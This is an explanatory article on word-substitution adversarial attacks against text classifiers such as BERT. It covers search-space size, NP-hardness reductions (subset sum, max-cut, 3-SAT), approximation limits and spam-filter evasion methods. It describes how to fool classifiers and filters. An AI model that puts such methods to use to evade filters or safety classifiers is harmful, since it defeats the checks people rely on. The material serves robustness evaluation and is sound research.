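# Word-substitution attacks on text classifiers: how hard the search is, and how close heuristic searches come to the worst case

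## What does a word-substitution attack search for, and how large is the search?

A word-substitution attack replaces some of the words in a text with permitted substitutes, usually near-synonyms, to make a text classifier err. A text classifier is a program that gives each text a label, such as positive or negative for a film review. The substitutes should preserve the meaning, so that a human reader would keep the original label. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a review from the IMDB collection of film reviews that contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". A neural network with ordinary training labelled the review negative, but labelled it positive when "found" was replaced with "discovered".

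Researchers mostly run these attacks to measure robustness. They attack hundreds or thousands of texts and report how many keep their label. A text of ordinary length has far more permitted rewordings than anyone can test, so the result depends on which ones the attack tries.

### The parts of an attack

The classifier under attack is called the victim model. In the common black-box setting, the attacker can only submit a text and see the probability the model assigns to each label. Each submission is called a query.

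TextAttack, a software library for running attacks on language models, builds every attack from four components. The goal function defines success, which typically means getting the classifier to output any wrong label. The transformation generates changes to the text, which in this case are word swaps. Constraints rule out changes that would damage grammar or meaning, and the search method chooses which of the remaining texts to try.

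The transformation and the constraints together determine the search space, which is the set of all texts that an attack can produce from one input by substituting words. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses three such spaces. The first draws each word's substitutes from its nearest neighbours among word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words of similar meaning close together. The second uses WordNet, a database of English words and their synonyms, and the third uses HowNet, a knowledge base that breaks word meanings into smaller units. In all three, a substitute must have the same part of speech as the original word, and the new text must score at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the old one. The attack cannot replace stop words (very common words such as "the") or change the same word twice.

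It matters that the original text determines the allowed substitutes. In the 2018 attack of Alzantot and colleagues, the permitted swaps depended on the altered text, so one swap could allow or rule out others, and a word could end up several substitutions away from the original. Jia and colleagues fixed the substitutes in advance and allowed one change per word. To measure how far chains of near-synonyms drift, they also linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours. This put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

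The attacker needs more than a yes or no from each query to guide the search, so it maximises a score. Yoo and colleagues use one minus the probability of the correct label. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses the probability of a chosen wrong label. The two scores are equal when the classifier has only two labels.

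Two budgets limit the attacker. The edit budget, *m*, is the largest number of words that may change. Lei and colleagues define the attack as a search for the text with the highest score among all texts in the search space that differ from the original in at most *m* words. *SEP-Attack* (2026), which swaps only nouns, verbs, adverbs and adjectives, instead limits a measured distance between the original and the changed text. The query budget is the largest number of times the search may run the victim model while attacking one input. Yoo and colleagues tried budgets of up to 20,000 queries on long Yelp reviews and up to 3,000 on shorter texts.

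Most attackers stop at the first text that changes the prediction. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes finding any such text from finding one with the fewest changed words, proving that none exists, and counting them. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs for which the search finds a text that changes the prediction. Papers on efficiency, such as *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025), also report the average number of queries.

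An attack's success rate depends on both its search method and its search space, the set of altered texts it is allowed to consider, and the search space can matter more. Yoo and colleagues ran the same greedy search, which repeatedly makes the single best substitution, against BERT, a neural language model, on Yelp reviews. It succeeded on 39.5% of texts with word-vector substitutes and on 93.2% with HowNet substitutes. With word-vector substitutes, the success rates of the ten search methods they tried ranged only from 29.9% to 47.2%. They criticise earlier work for changing the search method and the search space at the same time. For example, the paper that introduced the greedy attack TextFooler compared it with Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, although the two attacks filtered their texts with different language tools.

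### Counting the texts

Suppose a text has *W* replaceable words and each has *T* substitutes. Every position then offers *T* + 1 choices, counting the original word. The choices multiply, and one of the resulting texts is the original, so there are

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

altered texts. Where the words have different numbers of substitutes, the same reasoning applies with each word's own number of choices. Lei and colleagues illustrate their set-up with the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe". "Like" and "cafe" have three substitutes each, "eat", "lunch", "in" and "this" have two each, and "I" and "to" have none. That gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 1,296 texts, or 1,295 without the original, from a sentence of eight words.

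An edit budget shrinks the count. To change exactly *i* words, the attacker first chooses which *i* of the *W* positions to change and then picks one of *T* substitutes at each. Adding up over all permitted values of *i* gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \binom{W}{i}\, T^i .$$

The example below uses a text with 20 replaceable words and eight substitutes for each, the same number of neighbours per word that Jia and colleagues started with. The times assume a victim model that processes a thousand texts per second.

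| Edit budget *m* | Altered texts | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | under a second |
| 2 | 12,320 | 12 seconds |
| 3 | 596,000 | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 20,441,120 | 5.7 hours |
| 5 | 528,476,192 | 6 days |
| 20 (no limit) | about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 385 million years |

When a constraint applies to the whole text, these counts are upper limits, because the constraint can forbid a combination of swaps that are each acceptable alone. Even after Jia and colleagues filtered their substitutes with a language model to remove nonsense, IMDB reviews had a median of 10³¹ permitted versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A review with about 32 replaceable words, each with all eight substitutes, would have the median number of versions.

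If an attacker can change at most a fixed number of words, *m*, trying every possible text takes only polynomial time, as Yang and colleagues proved. This means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the text's length. With *n* words and at most *v* candidates per word, the number of texts is of order (*nv*)ᵐ. They ran this enumeration against BERT with at most five substitutes per word. For single sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 words, ruling out a successful attack of up to four changes took 46 seconds on average. For IMDB reviews, averaging 215 words, the same check took about four minutes for two changes and 6,448 seconds, nearly two hours, for three. They left out four changes on IMDB because the computation took too long. The exact worst case can therefore be computed for short texts or very few edits, but because *m* is an exponent, the computation soon becomes too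 slow as more edits are allowed.

### A three-word example

The later arguments use a toy classifier whose input has three words. Word 1 has one substitute, A, word 2 has one, B, and word 3 has two, P and Q. The classifier has three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, with weights 1, 1 and 1.5. Substitute A switches on *a*, B switches on *b*, P switches on both *a* and *b*, and Q switches on *c*. The original words switch on nothing. The score is the total weight of the features that are on, and a feature counts once however many words switch it on. The prediction flips when the score is above 3.

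There are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 texts, including the original. A dash marks an original word.

| Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Features on | Score | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | – | none | 0 | no |
| A | – | – | *a* | 1 | no |
| – | B | – | *b* | 1 | no |
| A | B | – | *a*, *b* | 2 | no |
| – | – | P | *a*, *b* | 2 | no |
| A | – | P | *a*, *b* | 2 | no |
| – | B | P | *a*, *b* | 2 | no |
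| A | B | P | *a*, *b* | 2 | no |
| – | – | Q | *c* | 1.5 | no |
| A | – | Q | *a*, *c* | 2.5 | no |
| – | B | Q | *b*, *c* | 2.5 | no |
| A | B | Q | *a*, *b*, *c* | 3.5 | **yes** |

The best text uses substitutions A, B and Q, and scores 3.5. P has the highest score of any single substitution, but every text that contains P scores 2, because A and B then add features that are already on. The classifier is safe on this input with an edit budget of *m* = 2, where the best available score is 2.5, but not with *m* = 3.

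### What a failed search leaves open

Running the victim model on the altered text is enough to verify a successful attack, because the model outputs the wrong label. But when a search fails to find an attack, that doesn't prove that none exists. In the three-word example, only one of the eleven altered texts changes the prediction, and a search that tries five of the eleven at random misses it more than half the time.

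When a search fails in a larger space, it has checked a far smaller share of the possible texts. TextAttack's tutorial includes an attack that replaces words in news articles with "banana", so each word has only one substitute. Greedy search changes the label of eight out of ten articles and fails on the other two, using an average of 934 queries per article. An article with 40 replaceable words has 2⁴⁰ − 1 altered versions, about a trillion. The two failures are therefore weak evidence that no other combination of replacements would have worked.

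Yang and colleagues measured how rare the texts that flip a prediction are. For each of 1,000 inputs, they drew 5,000 random texts with up to a quarter of the words changed. For BERT on IMDB, they estimated that more than nine in ten of the possible texts kept the correct label for 90.66% of inputs. Yet their attack, under the same limit, succeeded on 89.9% of the IMDB reviews they tested. Most reviews that look safe under random rewording are therefore open to attack. If one text in a thousand flips the prediction, a thousand random tries will miss every such text about 37% of the time. A guided search does better than random tries, but it can also miss these texts if it stops early.

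An evaluator would like to know exhaustive accuracy, the share of inputs that the victim model classifies correctly on every text in the search space. This follows the definition of robustness in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), which requires the correct label on all permitted texts. As Jia and colleagues point out, accuracy under a heuristic attack can only overstate exhaustive accuracy, because the attack may have missed a text that the model misclassifies. Certified accuracy can understate it, because it counts only the inputs for which a proof shows that no text in the search space changes the prediction, and the proof method may fail on inputs that are safe.

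### NP-hardness and approximation ratios

Lei and colleagues proved that finding the highest-scoring text within an edit budget is NP-hard in general. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in time polynomial in the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. "Does any text in this search space score above 3?" is in NP because one query can confirm that a given text does. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, and whether P equals NP was still an open question in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

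The hardness result is consistent with Yang and colleagues' polynomial-time enumeration because they hold *m* fixed, whereas the hardness result lets *m* grow with the text. NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all inputs and victim models, so a particular classifier may still be easy to search.

The common reading of "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time" is no longer safe. It relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula whose clauses have three variables each. The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than 2^(εn) for every fixed ε above zero, and OpenAI released its own in October of the same year. This does not yet change anything for attacks on real texts. Szeider, in *OpenAI's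 claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers anything that fits in a computer's memory.

When the exact optimum is out of reach, an algorithm may still guarantee a fraction of the best possible score on every input. This fraction is its approximation ratio. Lei and colleagues, for example, derive a ratio of 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, for greedy search under a condition on the score. However, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain ratio, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) explains in *Podcast about the Topic*.

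An algorithm can meet its approximation ratio without changing the label, which is the attacker's goal. In the three-word example, the best score is 3.5, so an algorithm with a ratio of one half must return a text that scores at least 1.75. The text with P alone meets this guarantee with a score of 2, but the label changes only when the score is above 3.

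## Why is finding the most harmful substitution NP-hard?

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, it's enough to show that a fast algorithm for it would also quickly solve a known NP-hard problem. This is called a reduction from the known problem to the new one. Lei and colleagues reduce from subset sum, a known NP-hard problem about adding whole numbers. In Proposition 1, they prove that the attack is NP-hard for classifiers in general, and remains so even for some convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) scores.

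A proof that the attack is NP-hard must reduce a known NP-hard problem, such as subset sum, to the attack. An anonymised version of *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* instead reduces the attack to subset sum, which would show only that the attack is no harder than subset sum. The version with named authors corrects the direction. Its proof has two other weaknesses, but a different reduction avoids both and gives a stronger result.

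### The proof from subset sum

Subset sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target *W*. For the list 3, 5, 6, the answer is yes if the target is 9, because 3 + 6 = 9, and no if the target is 10.

Lei and colleagues turn such a list into a text with one word per number. A text classifier first converts each word into a vector, and in this construction only the vector's first coordinate matters. The original word *i* contributes *sᵢ*, the *i*-th number in the list, and its substitute contributes 0. The attacker may replace any number of words, so every subset of the list corresponds to a text that keeps the words for the numbers in the subset and replaces the rest. The classifier adds up the contributions and measures the squared distance between the sum and *W*.

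| Numbers kept | Sum | Squared distance to 9 | Squared distance to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 81 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 49 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 25 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| 3, 5 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 6 | 9 | **0** | 1 |
| 5, 6 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 14 | 25 | 16 |

An algorithm that always finds the text with the smallest squared distance also solves subset sum. The answer is yes if that distance is 0, as for the target 9, and no if it is above 0, as for the target 10. Writing down the text and the classifier takes little time, so a polynomial-time attack would give a polynomial-time algorithm for subset sum.

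### A maximum where the proof needs a minimum

Lei and colleagues define the attacker as maximising a score, so the formula in their appendix maximises the squared distance. But the argument works only if the distance is minimised, and the sentence after the formula describes a search for the best approximation to the target.

In the table, the largest squared distance is in the first row for both targets, so the maximum is at the same text whether the answer is yes or no. The same problem arises with any list of positive numbers. Squared distance grows in both directions away from *W*, so its maximum is always at the smallest or largest possible sum. The attacker can find it with two queries, one with every word replaced and one with none.

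Adding a minus sign fixes this. The score −(sum − *W*)² can reach its maximum of 0 exactly when some subset sums to the target *W*, so maximising it is NP-hard and the general half of Proposition 1 still holds. Raising *e* to the power of this score gives a value between 0 and 1, like a probability, and the same text maximises it.

The convex half doesn't follow, because squared distance is convex and its negative is therefore concave, or dome-shaped. A dome has a single peak, which would be easy to find if the attacker could partly replace words. The problem is hard only because the attacker must either keep or replace each word.

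### Subset sum is easy when the numbers are small

The second weakness remains after this fix. Subset sum is only *weakly* NP-hard, meaning its hard cases involve very large numbers. When the numbers are small, dynamic programming solves it quickly by keeping a list of the sums reached so far. For 3, 5 and 6, the list starts as {0}. Adding 3 extends it to {0, 3}, adding 5 extends it to {0, 3, 5, 8}, and adding 6 extends it to all eight sums in the table.

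Tracking sums takes less work than checking every subset because many subsets share a sum. A hundred whole numbers between 0 and 1,000 have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets but at most 100,001 different sums.

Computers store word vectors with limited precision. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits. If each of 200 words contributes a whole number that fits in 24 bits, there are at most about 3.4 billion different sums. A computer can handle that many sums, but it can't check all 2²⁰⁰ subsets. The subset-sum proof therefore doesn't rule out a fast exact attack on a classifier with numbers of ordinary size.

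When the numbers can be arbitrarily large, the known algorithms still take time that grows exponentially with the length of the list. The *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes an algorithm that takes time of order 2^(0.49*n*) for *n* numbers.

### A proof from maximum cut

The following proof of the convex claim uses no large numbers. It applies a standard fact about graphs to Lei and colleagues' definition of the attack, but it isn't from their paper.

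A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some pairs. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between the groups. Finding the largest cut is called the maximum-cut problem, and it is NP-hard.

To turn a graph into an attack, give the text one word per vertex and give the word vectors one coordinate per edge. Draw an arrow along each edge, in either direction. The vector *bᵢ* for vertex *i* has +1 in the coordinate of each edge that leaves *i*, −1 for each edge that arrives at *i*, and 0 for every other edge. (Together these vectors form the graph's signed incidence matrix.) The original word *i* contributes +*bᵢ*, and its only substitute contributes −*bᵢ*. The score is the squared length of the sum:

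$$\text{score} = \Big\lVert \sum_{i} x_i\, b_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad x_i = +1 \text{ if word } i \text{ is kept},\; -1 \text{ if it is replaced}.$$

The coordinate for an edge from vertex *i* to vertex *j* depends only on the words for those two vertices, and its value is *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*. If the attacker keeps both words or replaces both, the value is 0. If it replaces only one, the value is 2 or −2, and its square is 4. The kept words and the replaced words form the two sides of a cut. Each edge between the sides adds 4 to the score and every other edge adds nothing, so the score is four times the size of the cut.

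In the smallest interesting case, a triangle with arrows from vertex 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 3, the vectors are *b*₁ = (1, 0, 1), *b*₂ = (−1, 1, 0) and *b*₃ = (0, −1, −1).

| Words replaced | Sum of the vectors | Score | Edges cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−2, 0, −2) | 8 | 2 |
| 2 | (2, −2, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, −2, −2) | 8 | 2 |
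| 1 and 3 | (−2, 2, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | (2, 0, 2) | 8 | 2 |
| all | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The best score is 8 and the maximum cut is 2. No cut of a triangle contains all three edges, because two of the three vertices must be in the same group.

Squared length is a convex function, so this proves what Lei and colleagues claimed. Because the vectors contain only −1, 0 and 1, it also shows that the attack is *strongly* NP-hard, that is, NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small. So no shortcut like the list of sums can work in general unless P = NP.

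Word vectors of ordinary size are large enough for this. The vectors of *n* words span at most *n* dimensions, and rotating them into *n*-dimensional space doesn't change any lengths. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* uses networks with 300-dimensional word vectors, which could therefore encode any graph with up to 300 vertices. The classifier is the artificial part, because it only adds up vectors and squares the result.

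*The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (2009) studies the same mathematical problem in its general form, where plus and minus signs are chosen to maximise a quadratic expression that is never negative. It notes that maximum cut is a special case.

### How close can a fast algorithm get?

The score is exactly four times the size of the cut, so a text with 90% of the best score gives a cut with 90% of the largest possible size. Any limit on approximating maximum cut therefore also applies to approximating this attack.

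In 1998 researchers proved that guaranteeing more than 83/84 of the maximum cut is NP-hard, and in 2001 the complexity theorist Johan Håstad lowered the limit to 16/17, about 94.1%. In August 2026, *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* still described 16/17 as the best limit proved without assuming any conjecture beyond P ≠ NP. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, OpenAI proved in October that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above about 87.8% is NP-hard.

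The limit can't go any lower for maximum cut, because an algorithm that Goemans and Williamson published in 1995 achieves 0.878. The algorithm first gives each vertex an arrow of length 1 in many dimensions instead of a plus or minus sign, as *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) describes. An edge whose arrows form an angle θ has the value (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The algorithm can find the best arrangement of arrows in polynomial time. It then cuts the space in half at random through the origin and groups the vertices by which half their arrows fall in. The cut separates two arrows with probability θ/π. At the worst angle, about 134 degrees, that probability is 0.878 times the edge's value.

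For the triangle, the best arrangement has three arrows 120 degrees apart, and each edge counts as 0.75. The relaxed total is 2.25, so no text can score above 4 × 2.25 = 9. The true maximum is 8, and the algorithm always finds a text with that score because every slice puts two arrows on one side and one on the other.

The limit is slightly looser if each word interacts with few others. In *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs*, Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues (2026) improve the ratio by an amount of order 1/(*d* log *d*) for graphs in which no vertex has more than *d* edges. They do this by shifting each vertex's rounding according to its neighbours. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better.

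Word vectors don't have to come from a graph, though, and for arbitrary vectors the limit is stricter. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) explains that if each word contributes either +*b* or −*b*, where *b* can be any vector, and there is no edit budget, the best known polynomial-time guarantee is 2/π, about 63.7%. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011) describes a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger constant fraction if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI's proof of that conjecture comes with a certificate for the proof checker Lean.

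So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time search method falls well short of the worst case on some classifiers of this kind.

### When the problem is easy

In the maximum-cut construction, the effect of replacing one word depends on which others the attacker has replaced. Without such interactions, the problem is easy. If the score is linear, each word adds its own amount regardless of the rest, so the attacker can find the best substitute for each word separately and make the *m* substitutions with the largest positive gains over the original words. With *n* words and *k* choices for each, this takes about *nk* evaluations and a sort.

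Lei and colleagues use this to explain gradient-based attacks. The gradient of a score measures how fast the score changes as each coordinate of the word vectors changes. An attacker with access to the model's internals can compute the gradient at the original text and treat the score as if it continued in a straight line from there. The attacker can maximise this linear, first-order approximation in polynomial time (Proposition 2).

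The proof in the appendix has a small error: it weights each word by the contribution of its best choice without subtracting the contribution of the original word. Suppose one word contributes 5 and its substitute 5.1, while another contributes 0 and its substitute 1. An attacker who may change only one word should change the second, for a gain of 1 rather than 0.1, but the appendix's formula gives the first word the larger weight. Subtracting the original contribution corrects the formula, and the proposition holds.

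The first-order approximation itself can be badly wrong. In the triangle, the vectors of the original text add up to zero, so the gradient of squared length is also zero. The approximation therefore predicts that no substitution will change the score, but any single substitution raises it from 0 to 8. The approximation fails in the same way for any graph with edges, because the +1 and −1 of each edge cancel in the original text, and replacing a word at either end of an edge raises the score.

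Lei and colleagues give two reasons to expect gradient methods to do poorly on real networks as well. Common network components make the score change abruptly, and the vectors of synonyms may not be close together. *Discrete Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* reports experiments consistent with this. In attacks on a convolutional network that changed up to 20% of the words in Yelp reviews, a gradient method succeeded on 9.1% of texts and greedy search on 45.0%.

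Enumeration also solves the problem in polynomial time when the edit budget is fixed. Yang and colleagues describe a procedure that builds the possible texts one position at a time and always finds the best one. To make it fast for larger budgets, they keep only the *K* most promising texts at each step, so it can miss the best one.

A budget set as a *share* of the text doesn't help in the same way, because finding the most harmful text within a budget of, say, 20% is still NP-hard. In the maximum-cut construction, replacing a group of words gives the same score as replacing all the others, so the attacker never needs to change more than half the words. Adding filler words that don't affect the score can make that half an arbitrarily small share of the text. For example, a graph with 100 vertices and 150 filler words gives a text of 250 words. A 20% budget then allows 50 changes, which is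 enough to reach every cut.

### Early results on spam filters

Researchers studied these questions for spam filters well before the attacks on neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) considered an attacker who has complete knowledge of a naive Bayes filter, which adds up separate evidence from each word. Each change to a spam email carries a penalty, and the attacker wants to get the email past the filter with the smallest total penalty. Although the filter's score is linear, this problem is NP-hard if the penalties can be arbitrary.

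When every added word costs the same, a spammer can simply start with the words that lower the filter's score most. The choice is harder when costs differ. Suppose the spammer pays per letter and must lower the score by 10. A six-letter word lowers it by 7, and each of two five-letter words lowers it by 5. The six-letter word lowers the score most per letter, but it isn't enough alone, and adding a five-letter word brings the total to 11 letters. The two five-letter words are enough together and total 10 letters. Choosing items by value and cost in this way is the knapsack problem, which is only weakly NP-hard, like subset sum. Dalvi and colleagues round the filter's numbers and use dynamic programming to find the cheapest changes to any desired precision.

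Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails. In one experiment, the attacker could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet. The filter missed 94 of the spam emails before the attack and 408 after it. Because the search is exact apart from rounding, no permitted combination of synonyms would have gotten the other 73 past the filter. The search took less than 5 milliseconds per email on average. They also built a filter that anticipated the attack, and it missed 164.

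Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker submits messages and learns only whether the filter blocks each one. The filter is linear and checks which words are present. It adds up their weights and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold.

Even determining whether a word ever affects such a filter's decision can be hard. Lowd and Meek prove this with a reduction from subset sum. Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 6, a fourth has weight 0.5, and the filter blocks any message whose total exceeds 9. A message with the words weighted 3 and 6 totals exactly 9 and gets through, but adding the fourth word raises the total to 9.5 and the filter blocks it. With a threshold of 10, the fourth word never changes the outcome, because no combination of the other weights totals exactly 10. Deciding whether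 the fourth word matters is therefore the same as solving subset sum. This proof also relies on large numbers for the hard cases.

The attacker can do well without settling that question. If all changes count equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm uses polynomially many queries to find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from a legitimate email that the filter accepts and treats each difference from the spam message as a change. It then undoes any change it can without getting the message blocked, and replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where possible. When neither step is possible, the message has at most twice the minimum number of changes. Otherwise, some change in the best solution would do more to get the message through than two of the current ones together, and the algorithm would have found that swap.

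Lowd and Meek tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with three different word lists. Depending on the filter, 16% to 28% of runs failed at the start because the attacker couldn't find any single word that changed the outcome. In the rest, the typical result was within 17% of the minimum number of changes, and the worst was 50% above it. They could measure these gaps because the minimum is easy to compute for a linear filter when every word change counts equally. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst run took about 6.5 million.

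## Does the hardness hold for neural networks, transformers and prompts?

The classifier in the maximum-cut proof adds up word vectors and squares the result, which no real text classifier does. Neural networks are built from simpler parts, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) used in the proofs below. A ReLU adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the total *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). One layer of these units is enough to make the attack NP-hard.

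### Writing a logical formula as a classifier

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a network and linear conditions on its inputs and outputs, whether any input that meets the input conditions produces an output that meets the output conditions. An attack has this form, with input conditions that describe the permitted changes and an output condition that a wrong label gets the highest score.

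They reduce 3-SAT to this problem. The reduction is easy to follow for text, using a formula with four variables and three clauses from Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*:

(*x*₁ or *x*₂ or *x*₃) and (not *x*₁ or *x*₂ or not *x*₃) and (not *x*₂ or *x*₃ or *x*₄).

The text has one word per variable, and each word has one substitute. Keeping word *i* makes *xᵢ* false, which the word vector stores as 0. Replacing it makes *xᵢ* true, stored as 1. A negated variable counts as 1 − *xᵢ*. Each clause gets one ReLU, which computes 1 minus the sum of the clause's three terms:

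$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3) \\ u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(1 - (1 - x_1) - x_2 - (1 - x_3)) \\ u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(1 - (1 - x_2) - x_3 - x_4) \end{aligned}$$

The unit outputs 1 if all three terms are false and 0 if exactly one is true. If two or three are true, the total inside the brackets is negative, so the ReLU sets the output to 0. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true terms could offset a clause with none. The classifier adds the three outputs to count the violated clauses, and changes its label only when the count is 0.

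| Words replaced | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Violated clauses | Prediction flips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

Ten of the sixteen texts flip this prediction, so the attack is easy here. A formula with hundreds of variables may have only a few satisfying assignments, or none. An algorithm that always finds an adversarial text when one exists would therefore solve 3-SAT. This proof has no edit budget, so the attacker may replace every word.

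Numeric inputs, such as sensor readings, complicate the hardness proof because they can take any value between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues add units that are supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange show that these units let every value through. Setting all inputs to ½ would satisfy any formula, because the three terms of each clause add up to 1.5. Sälzer and Lange repair the proof with two ReLUs that compute |*x* − ½| − ½, which is 0 only when *x* is 0 or 1. They also fill a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP, by showing that a suitable input never needs too many digits. Text needs neither repair, because the attacker chooses from a list.

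Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer. They separately prove the same for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. With numeric inputs, the problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs is fixed, because an algorithm can try every combination of active and inactive units and solve a linear program for each.

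That last result doesn't carry over to text. Two ReLUs can compute the distance between a sum and a target *W*, since |*s* − *W*| = ReLU(*s* − *W*) + ReLU(*W* − *s*). The subset-sum proof needs only this distance, so attacking a text classifier with two hidden units can be weakly NP-hard.

### The fewest words to change

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied models whose inputs are lists of yes-or-no features. Their "minimum change required" problem is to decide whether changing at most *k* features in a given list alters a given model's prediction. If every word has exactly one substitute, this is the same as deciding whether a word-substitution attack can succeed with an edit budget of *k*.

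The problem is easy for any linear score, including a perceptron, which is a linear classifier with a threshold. It is also easy for a decision tree, which checks one feature at each branching point until it reaches a label. The algorithm works upwards from the labels, counting the changes each branch needs. At each branching point, it adds 1 to the count for the branch that requires changing the feature, then keeps the smaller of the two counts. The counts are correct because no path checks the same feature twice.

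For networks with hidden layers, the problem is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues reduce vertex cover to it, which is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most *k* vertices that touches every edge. They write the graph as a logical formula and translate the formula into ReLUs. A shorter construction uses one word per vertex and one unit per edge, ReLU(1 − *xᵤ* − *xᵥ*), where *xᵤ* is 1 if the attacker has replaced the word for vertex *u* and 0 otherwise. Each unit outputs 1 until the attacker replaces a word at either end of its edge, and the prediction flips when every unit outputs 0. In a triangle, replacing one word leaves the unit for the opposite edge at 1, so the attacker needs two edits.

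Replacing every word always fools the vertex-cover classifier, so finding an adversarial text is hard only when few replacements are allowed. With the 3-SAT classifier, finding one is hard even with no limit on replacements.

Barceló and colleagues also settle two related questions, about proving that no change works and about counting:

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
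|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most *k* changes alter the prediction? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| If some words stay fixed and the rest may change, is the prediction always the same? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many of those texts get a given label? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Exhaustive accuracy depends on the answer to the second question, which is coNP-complete for multilayer networks. A single adversarial text proves that the answer is no, but no known method gives a short proof whenever the answer is yes. Evaluators who want to prove that a model is safe therefore face the same worst-case difficulty as attackers.

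#P is the counting version of NP. For perceptrons, a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate the count to any chosen percentage. Barceló and colleagues show that this is impossible for multilayer networks under standard assumptions. Random sampling, which Yang and colleagues used to estimate how many texts keep their label, avoids this barrier only because its error is an absolute margin, which can hide a very small share of adversarial texts.

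### Approximate answers are hard too

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that the problem is hard in the worst case even if an attacker accepts a few more edits than necessary. Given a ReLU network and a point that it classifies, the task is to estimate, within a guaranteed ratio, the size of the smallest change to the point that alters the prediction. The proof builds on the difficulty of approximating set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element.

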